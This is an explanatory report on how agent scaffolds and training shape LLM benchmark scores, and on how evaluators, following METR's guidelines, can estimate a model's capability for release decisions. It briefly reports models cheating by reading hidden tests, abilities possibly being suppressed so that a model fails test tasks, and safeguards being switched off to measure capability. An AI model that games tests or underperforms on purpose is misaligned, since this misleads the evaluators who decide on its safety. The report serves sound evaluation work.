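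They then trained the model with each kind of supervision separately and with both together. They tested it on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, where a model has to call the right functions with the right arguments over several exchanges. The scaffolds differed mainly in how the model writes a call. The target scaffold used the model's built-in tool-call format, while the others used a JSON record or a line of Python.

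| Training of Qwen3-4B | Built-in format (target) | JSON | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 33.5% | 28.2% |
| Solved tasks in the other two formats | 8.5% | 47.4% | 52.5% |
| Rehearsal in the target format | 32.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Both of these | 58.8% | 50.8% | 50.9% |
| Solved tasks in the target format | 55.2% | 0.4% | 19.5% |
| Solved tasks in all three formats | 59.0% | 49.5% | 49.1% |

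Each kind of supervision alone left the model worse in the target format than no training. The model scored 58.8% when trained with both, about the same as when trained on solved tasks in all three formats. If the two separate effects had added up, the score would have been below zero.

Most likely, the solved tasks in JSON and Python taught the model something about function calling but also taught it to write calls in the wrong format for the target scaffold. Rehearsal restored the right format, and the model could then use what it had learned. Before rehearsal, the model still had much of what it needed, but a tester who saw only the 8.5% would have concluded that training had ruined it.

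The combination beat the untrained model by 14 points. The jump from 8.5% or 32.5% is much larger, but much of it came from undoing the damage that each kind of training did by itself. The rehearsals also used the same sort of functions as the real tasks, so they may have taught the model a little about those tasks.

A second benchmark, made of computer-generated reasoning puzzles, avoids both problems because the rehearsal consisted only of submitting an answer already given in the instructions. The target scaffold was Terminus-2. The untrained model scored 18.0%. It scored 19.8% after training on solved puzzles from other scaffolds, 20.0% after rehearsal, and 37.0% after both. Training on solved puzzles in Terminus-2 itself gave 54.7%, so the skills didn't carry over completely.

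On a benchmark of medical-record tasks, again with Terminus-2 as the target, the same four figures were 3.7%, 2.0%, 9.5% and 34.4%. The pattern held when Lee and colleagues repeated the main comparisons over several training runs.

Distilling a model on a single scaffold often hurt its performance with other scaffolds. Averaged over four training runs, distilling on the built-in format raised the model's score with that format from 44.6% to 53.8% but cut its score with JSON from 33.5% to 0.1%. Distilling on three scaffolds together mostly avoided such large drops, but with scaffolds the model had never seen, it beat the untrained model on only two of the benchmarks.

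### Does reinforcement learning cause the same damage?

Developers of agentic models rely heavily on reinforcement learning. When Lee and colleagues used it (GRPO) to train the same small model in one scaffold, they found no collapse. On the medical tasks, training in the benchmark's own scaffold raised the score in that scaffold from 36.1% to 59.8%, and scores in the other three stayed level or rose.

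A plausible reason is that GRPO trains the model only on text it wrote itself, so it builds on behaviour the model already has. In these experiments, distillation trained the model on the full text of runs it did not produce, including the scaffold's replies.

But there was little transfer either. The model gained 24 points in the training scaffold and 0, 1 and 7 points in the others, which is closer to fitting than to absorption. Gains spread better when the model had first learned several scaffolds through distillation. Training that model with GRPO in Terminus-2 alone then raised its score in the built-in tool-call format from 56.4% to 66.9%. A model may need some skill with a scaffold's interface before better task skills show up there.

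Lee and colleagues ran GRPO on the medical tasks and the puzzles but not on function calling, where distillation had done the most damage. Another experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can do similar damage.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained small models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, then merged the scaffold's 13 tools into five for testing. During training, a model went to a drawer with the call `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. After the merge, the same move required `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt described the new tools, so the model had the information it needed.

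The most minimal scaffold gave each tool a one-line description. After the tools changed, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in that scaffold with GRPO succeeded on 2.7% of the chores, while the same model without that training succeeded on 13.5%. When trained with a variant of GRPO that gives credit to individual steps, the model did well until the tools changed, and then its success rate fell by 47.8 points. Most of its calls used tools that didn't exist, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`.

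A model trained with that variant in a more informative scaffold lost only 17.3 points, from 86.9% to 69.6%, and 95.7% of its calls were in the correct format. That scaffold had fuller tool descriptions and listed the tools that would work at each step. Adding this scaffold only after training recovered little of the benefit.

Kim and colleagues' "minimal" scaffold had custom tools with poor documentation. A bare loop such as mini-SWE-agent has no custom tools and uses commands such as `grep`, which has the same name everywhere. Their result is therefore a warning about training on tools whose names may change. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes that problem in a commercial product whose staff add new skills to the scaffold every week, so a model that has memorised one version is soon out of date.

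### How much a model gains depends on where it trains

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe *Polar*, a training system that leaves a scaffold unchanged and records the messages between it and the model, so developers can train a model in a commercial product without seeing its code. They compared four scaffolds by using GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B in each one on the same 293 bug-fixing tasks, then testing each trained model on SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold where it had trained.

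| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

The model gained most in Codex, the scaffold it had used worst, and almost nothing in Qwen Code, the native scaffold for Qwen models. If training had mainly taught it to fix bugs, the gains should have been similar across scaffolds. Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain to Codex's unfamiliar tools and working style. The model seems to have learned to use the interface, which would also explain how 293 tasks could be enough.

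Training reduced the spread between the best and worst scaffolds from 31 points to 14. Xu and colleagues don't report how the model from the Codex run performs in the other scaffolds, so the table doesn't show whether any of the improvement carries over. The smaller spread alone doesn't establish that the model has absorbed what the scaffolds provided.

Sometimes training barely changes how much scaffolds matter. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on stored attempts from four scaffolds. Its average score in those scaffolds rose by 0.5 or 0.8 points, depending on how they compared rewards, while the best scaffold beat the worst by 7.1 points. They found no significant gain in a minimal scaffold that the model hadn't trained in. However, the model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in every scaffold on average, and learning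 from stored attempts is probably weaker than learning from fresh ones. A stronger training run might therefore do more.

Training across many scaffolds seems to help more. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026, *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*) made three versions of each of five parts of a scaffold: the prompt, tool format, feedback, context management and workflow. They chose 18 of the 243 possible combinations, so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared equally often, and trained models with GRPO on office-style tasks. The next table gives the models' average scores over three benchmarks in Claude Code, a scaffold none of them had trained in.

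| Model | Untrained | Trained in one scaffold | Trained in 18 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.5% | 28.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.0% | 35.4% | 41.2% |

Training in a single scaffold raised scores in Claude Code by 3 or 4 points, and training in 18 raised them by 9 to 13. Variety presumably makes it harder for the model to rely on any one format, so more of what it learns is about the tasks. How closely a model is fitted to a particular scaffold therefore depends on how it is trained. A developer who trains across many scaffolds could produce a model that works well in nearly all of them, and DeepSeek explains its own model's results this way.

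### Is a bare loop neutral?

Developers train models in bare loops, so a bare loop is not a neutral baseline for what a model can do unaided, although scaffold comparisons often treat it as one. The developers of mini-SWE-agent recommend it for training, PSRL's toolkit has a recipe for it, and Tang and colleagues used it as their starting scaffold. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that production scaffolds such as Codex are a poor fit for reinforcement learning in practice, so Xiaomi's engineers instead built a set of small training scaffolds that all start from the same minimal agent loop.

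A model that does as well in mini-SWE-agent as in an elaborate scaffold may just be more familiar with simple set-ups. DeepSeek's model, for example, did best in the two sparsest set-ups. That would make sense if training had taught it to do what scaffolds used to do, but also if it had practiced a lot with a bare shell. Shell commands are also common in pretraining data, which gives a bare loop a further advantage over any company's custom tools.

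Models should also do better in their native scaffolds, but the advantage is sometimes small. Claude Opus 5.5 did barely better in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 5 did about as well with either its shell or its file-editing tools removed. Small models are the most likely to depend on a particular interface. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, did far worse in a plain terminal than in Codex.

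The objection matters more for ranking models than for choosing a scaffold, since a simple scaffold that the model knows well is a good choice whatever the reason it works. If one developer trains in bare loops and another trains in its own product, a ranking that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent favours the first developer's model. Part of the difference in scores would then come from skill with the interface, but readers would take it for programming ability.

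### Improvements that only more training would reach

Some people who follow METR's work argue that training still has untapped potential. They point out that METR put a lot of effort into improving its own agents and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better-trained models. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, then showed that existing techniques had left a lot of potential unused. People who make this argument call the unused potential a post-training overhang, since post-training is whatever training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. They don't claim to know how much of it is left.

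PatchPilot's results illustrate the idea, because the same scaffold solved more than twice as many tasks with the reasoning model o3-mini as with GPT-4o. But the two models may differ in more than their post-training, since a newer model usually also has different data and a different architecture. Progress between releases therefore shows that new models improve results more than new scaffolds do, but it doesn't show that further training of an old model would have helped as much.

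A cleaner test compares how much training and scaffold work each add to the same model. Zhang and colleagues' experiment allows this comparison for two small Qwen models. In the next table, "best fixed scaffold" is one improved scaffold that an automatic search found. "Chosen per task" means that several language models voted on which of many modified scaffolds to use for each task. Neither method changed the model. The last column gives the result of training the model with GRPO in the ordinary scaffold. SWE-Gym tasks are bug fixes, and DBBench tasks are database work.

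| Model and benchmark | Untrained, ordinary scaffold | Best fixed scaffold | Chosen per task | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AppWorld | 31.9% | 36.3% | 45.4% | 49.0% |
| 4B, SWE-Gym | 17.5% | 20.0% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| 4B, DBBench | 56.9% | 60.1% | 66.8% | 64.0% |
| 9B, AppWorld | 39.7% | 42.9% | 50.1% | 53.3% |
| 9B, SWE-Gym | 20.6% | 23.1% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| 9B, DBBench | 60.2% | 62.8% | 69.8% | 67.0% |

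Training beat the best fixed scaffold every time, by 2 to 13 points. This would suggest that most of the remaining improvement lies in training if scaffold work meant finding one good scaffold, but choosing a scaffold for each task beat training on two of the three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues developed that method, so they may have put more work into it than into plain GRPO, and the models that voted may have contributed knowledge of their own. Even so, the table doesn't support the claim that only training can improve these models' performance further.

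*Harness-Zero* reports a similar result, with its small model doing nearly as well untrained in a specialised scaffold as it did after training in a bare loop. In Polar, switching scaffolds helped more than training. The untrained Qwen model scored 3.8% in Codex, and training on 293 tasks raised that to 26.4%, but moving the untrained model to Pi would have given 34.2%. Training and scaffold changes also work together. Tang and colleagues gained 4 points from GRPO in mini-SWE-agent, and almost 10 more by adding hints during training and improving the tools.

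These are all small models, which have the most to gain from scaffolds. It is unclear whether scaffold work would help a frontier model as much as training. The near-zero scaffold gaps on coding benchmarks suggest it might not, but they show only that the usual scaffolds don't help and leave open whether more training would.

A benchmark gain from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can also be weak evidence of better general ability. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested public models that other groups had fine-tuned on runs of SWE-bench-style bug fixing. They used new tasks, which were to write a missing method, finish a half-written one, or repair a broken one in Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The fine-tuned models showed limited gains or none over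 the models they started from, both on these tasks and on a separate benchmark of programming puzzles.

These new tasks didn't involve an agent. The fine-tuned models may have learned mainly interface competence, meaning how to find their way around a project and submit a patch through a scaffold, which wouldn't help on these tasks. If so, their higher SWE-bench scores are another case of fitting. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to find out what it can do faces the same ambiguity, since a higher score may come from an ability the model already had, a new skill, or practice with the test's format.

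## How should evaluators test newer models?

Some evaluators want to compare models, as a leaderboard does. Others want an upper bound on what a model could do, often to decide whether it is safe to release. A bare loop is better suited to comparing models than to finding that bound.

A fair comparison only needs conditions that affect every model in about the same way. If a plain shell lowers every model's score by 5 points, the ranking doesn't change. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, which found that changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. A bare loop favours models that trained in one, but it is short, public and the same for everyone.

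Comparisons are less reliable when each developer picks the scaffold. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, and each developer's figures put its own model ahead. OpenAI's figures are 88.0% for its own GPT-5.5 and 84.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's figures, from mini-SWE-agent, are about 81% for GPT-5.5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5. Another R&D World (2026) article lists a third score for GPT-5.5, 83.4% in Codex.

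An upper bound on a model's capability has to allow for people who try harder than the evaluator did. METR (2024) gives three reasons in its guidelines on elicitation. Someone who steals the model, or works for its developer, could fine-tune it. Users will try many prompts and tools. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. A score from one bare loop is therefore a lower bound, and treating it as an upper bound could let a dangerous model through. In a companion report, METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin for improvements that come after the test.

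### What a score from one scaffold measures

Starace argues that a published score mixes what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. Forecasts that extend a trend in such scores have the same problem. METR accepts that this applies to its time horizons and treats them as reasonable lower bounds. Its researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models they tested and did less tuning for the others.

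Starace ran his GAIA experiment to measure the size of the scaffold's effect. He had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for some model on the easier questions, and the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 exceeded that however he counted crashed runs. The effect also differed between models (p < 0.0001).

The scaffolds' different tools complicate his comparison, but they matter less to an evaluator because tools are part of the scaffold. The ReAct loop was the unmodified default for GAIA in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator who ran that default could have scored Claude Opus 4.7 up to 28 points lower on the harder questions than with the best of the three scaffolds.

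On the harder questions, the simplest loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 6.4 for the scaffold that writes a plan first. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the plan-first scaffold was both the most accurate combination on those questions and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to find out whether a score depends on the first. The gaps he found between scaffolds may not carry over to other benchmarks, or to models with their reasoning modes on, but the same check would work there.

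### Six steps

METR's guidelines and the scaffold experiments of 2026 suggest the following procedure:

1. Run a bare loop several times on every task.
2. Read the transcripts for plumbing faults and cheating, then repair the faults and run everything again.
3. Raise the token budget until the score levels off.
4. Run the native scaffold and one with a very different design.
5. Count the tasks that any scaffold solved, and correct for the extra attempts.
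6. Decide whether further training is worth trying.

METR calls its guidelines informed guesses and had not tested them when it published them.

The following example illustrates the steps with invented results of realistic size. A team is testing a new model on 200 tasks, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 60% of them in one attempt.

In the bare loop, the model solves an average of 78 tasks (39%) over three runs. Before trusting this figure, the team should check its setup by reproducing a published score for another model. CAIS got 54.7% with GPT-5.4 in Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%, so even a careful reproduction can be a few points off. METR also treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a sign of poor elicitation.

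Next the team reads the failures from one run. METR sorts failures into three classes:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. METR includes refusals on ethical grounds here, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
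- A trade-off is a failure whose fix would help on this task but might hurt on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

Evaluators should fix spurious failures wherever they find them. They should work on real failures only with a separate set of development tasks, to avoid tuning the agent to the test. They can treat trade-offs either way, as long as they decide in advance.

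In the example, 14 of the 122 failures are spurious. The scaffold stopped nine slow commands too early, and the grader rejected five correct answers because of a stray space. The team fixes both faults and reruns all 200 tasks. Rerunning only the failed tasks would give the model a second chance at its failures without testing whether its successes were lucky.

Evaluators should read successful runs as well as failed ones. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it dropped seven faulty tasks found by reading failed runs, and the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it catches only errors that hurt the model. Before dropping those tasks, METR had also searched for cheating and found 14 clear cases. Counting them as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours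 45 minutes.

The invented model now solves 94 tasks per run, but it passed four of them by reading the hidden tests. That leaves 90 (45%).

To check whether the token budget is large enough, the team calculates the score at every smaller budget, as METR did for Claude Code. The model solves 72 tasks within 1 million tokens, 83 within 2 million and 90 within the limit of 4 million. The score is still rising, so the team runs the tasks again with a limit of 16 million. The model now solves 95 tasks within 8 million tokens and 96 within 16 million, so the team treats the score as having levelled off. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Some models' scores jump just before the limit because the scaffold reminds them to submit when the tokens are nearly gone. Such a jump doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs a larger budget.

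The native scaffold comes next because the developer may have trained the model in it. The other scaffold should differ in whatever the tasks depend on. For a long game, it should keep the history differently, and for unfamiliar work, it should supply written knowledge of the field. The team here chooses a scaffold with advisers and raters.

Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* used a similar design to select difficult tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on each task, both in their native scaffolds and in Terminus-2, with three attempts per combination. It kept a task only if at most 6 of the 18 attempts succeeded, so a task that was hard in just one scaffold was less likely to be included.

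With the same repairs and budget, the invented model solves 100 tasks in its native scaffold and 93 in the scaffold with raters.

### Correcting for extra attempts

To separate hidden ability from luck, evaluators can compare three attempts in the best scaffold with one attempt in each of three scaffolds, since the model gets three attempts at every task either way.

| Invented model | Tasks solved out of 200 | Score |
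|---|---|---|
| Bare loop, first runs | 78 | 39% |
| Bare loop, after repairs | 90 | 45% |
| Bare loop, larger budget | 96 | 48% |
| Scaffold with advisers and raters | 93 | 46.5% |
| Native scaffold | 100 | 50% |
| Native scaffold, any of three attempts | 119 | 59.5% |
| Three scaffolds, any of one attempt in each | 126 | 63% |

The three scaffolds together solved 26 more tasks than the native scaffold solves in a typical run. Three attempts in the native scaffold would have gained 19 tasks, so at most 7 of the 26 come from using different scaffolds. Suppose 11 tasks were solved only by the mixed scaffolds and 4 only by the three native attempts. The advantage of mixing scaffolds is then 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.8, so it could be zero.

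METR made a similar calculation, but to find the longest time horizon its tasks could measure. An imagined agent that did as well on each task as the best agent METR had tried on it had a horizon of about 10 hours. METR warns that this figure is biased well upwards, because the calculation uses whichever agent was luckiest on each task. It also doubts that anyone could build an agent that would perform nearly as well with one attempt per task.

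The score the team should use depends on the danger. The developer's promise concerns a single attempt, so the relevant score is 50%, below the threshold of 60%. If the tasks were break-ins to computer systems, an attacker could try repeatedly and would know when an attempt had worked. The scores for three attempts, 59.5% and 63%, would then be more realistic, and the developer should have accounted for repeated attempts in its promise.

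### When to try further training

Training costs more than changing a scaffold, so the team should first check whether a plausible gain would change its decision. In a typical run with the native scaffold, the invented model fails 100 tasks. In 24 of them, the team finds that the model had a sound approach but gave up early or submitted untested work, even after a prompt told it not to. METR counts these as spurious failures, which a little fine-tuning can often fix. If training fixed all 24, the score would rise to 62%, above the threshold, so the team should try it. If there were only eight such failures, the score would rise to 54% at most, and the team could reasonably stop.

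The team should train on separate tasks and test on the original 200. Some of the gain may still come from practice with the format, but that matters less for a safety decision if someone who wanted to misuse the model could do the same training.

Outside evaluators usually can't retrain a company's model. They have to ask the company what its own staff have tried.

### Relying on the developer's word

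METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve a model's score dramatically. The developer is in a much better position to know, so METR asked OpenAI for assurances when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It sent a checklist on 5 November 2025 and received answers to the most critical questions five days later. Three of the assurances concerned elicitation:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.
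- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results.
- It had shared with METR any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

METR did not independently verify the statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. OpenAI could truthfully make the last statement even if it had not looked for a better scaffold, or if it knew of one that helped moderately.

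METR tested the model in Codex and measured a time horizon of under an hour, much worse than the 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold, though it couldn't use exactly the same tasks. This result supports METR's later finding that Codex and Claude Code don't clearly beat its own scaffolds, but it can't rule out a better scaffold that neither METR nor OpenAI had built. METR's 2024 guidelines propose a stronger test, in which another team later tries to improve the score significantly.

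OpenAI's staff also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, and that the arrangement shouldn't be considered formal oversight.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied even more on the developer. According to METR's account in Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026), its assessment rested mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests itself. If Anthropic's scaffold had held the model back on the 212 benchmarks, METR could have underestimated the model too.

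### The scaffolds in developers' reports

Anthropic's system card, which covers Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, does identify the scaffold for many benchmarks, and the choices vary:

| Benchmark | Scaffold |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Code with its `--bare` option |
| ProgramBench | mini-SWE-agent, without the usual six-hour limit |
| ExploitBench (attacks on known software flaws) | The benchmark authors' own scaffold, the same for every model |
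| Legal Agent Benchmark | Anthropic's version, with a shell and Python where the public one has six tools |
| CursorBench | The scaffold in the programming product Cursor |

Some of these scaffold choices make sense for comparing models and others for showing one model at its best, but they make scores hard to follow over time. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page of notes on that benchmark, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, in Terminus-2 and warned that OpenAI had used a specialised scaffold for GPT-5.4. Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent for Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June and Claude Code for version 4.0 in September. The benchmark and the scaffold both changed each time, so the three scores don't form a trend.

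Public rankings have the same limitation. Terminal-Bench labels each score on version 3.0 with its scaffold, such as 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. But with one score per model, readers can't tell how much of the score comes from the scaffold.

Reporting results from two configurations is more informative than reporting one, because the second can show gains that an ordinary run would miss. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol two scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 88.8% normally and 91.9% in a mode that uses sub-agents. On ExploitBench, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 both in the usual way and with a scaffold that told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This simple change slightly raised the average number of goals it reached per attempt, from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16.

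Anthropic also compared one agent with teams of agents on ProgramBench. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed, but used more tokens. Time matters for some risks, because a defender has less chance to respond to an attack that takes half as long.

The safeguards around a model can also affect its score. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. A company that wants to know what its model could do if someone bypassed or removed the safeguards needs the second figure. For that reason, Anthropic switched off the safeguards for its cybersecurity tests.

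In its assessment of biological risk, Anthropic found that better scaffolds and prompts partly fixed some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, but that gaps in its knowledge and its ability to generate ideas remained "even with persistent effort". This is part of why Anthropic judges that the model can't replace a rare expert. A failure that remains after serious attempts to fix it is much better evidence of a limit than one low score, though outsiders can't easily judge how persistent the effort was.

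### The case for stopping early

Building and tuning a scaffold takes skilled people's time, and the small gaps Liu and Han found on SWE-bench Verified suggest that this work often helps recent models little. The next model release can also make a tuned scaffold obsolete. Outside evaluators, who may have only two weeks with a model, could test it on more tasks instead of tuning a scaffold.

In the online discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a participant argues that elicitation research is harmful whether or not it succeeds. If evaluators fail to draw out the relevant abilities, they create unjustified confidence. If they succeed, they have done public work on making models more capable. The discussion also includes the suggestion that better scaffolds wouldn't raise SWE-bench scores much, since model developers advertise those scores but Claude Code and Cursor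 don't.

The best reply is that evaluators can still make an occasional large error even when the average gain from a better scaffold is small. The worst results in the 2026 experiments often came from basic software faults, which testers can find by reading transcripts, without building a new scaffold. A second scaffold is usually an existing program, so the main expense is computing time. The invented team made 3,000 attempts, from five sets of three runs on 200 tasks. Liu and Han's hard bug fixes cost roughly 40 cents each with Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, the team's attempts would cost about $1,200, though tasks that use millions of tokens would cost far more. Evaluators can also publish their scores while keeping a powerful scaffold private, which weakens the second half of the dilemma.

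How many of the six steps a team completes should depend on how close the model's score is to the threshold for a decision. If the threshold is 60% and a model fixes 20% of bugs after its testers have corrected faults in the test setup, another scaffold is very unlikely to close the gap, and the team can stop. At 55%, the team should complete all six steps. It might also need to do so at a much lower score on long interactive tasks, because GPT-6 Astra's results in the two ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds were 37 points apart.
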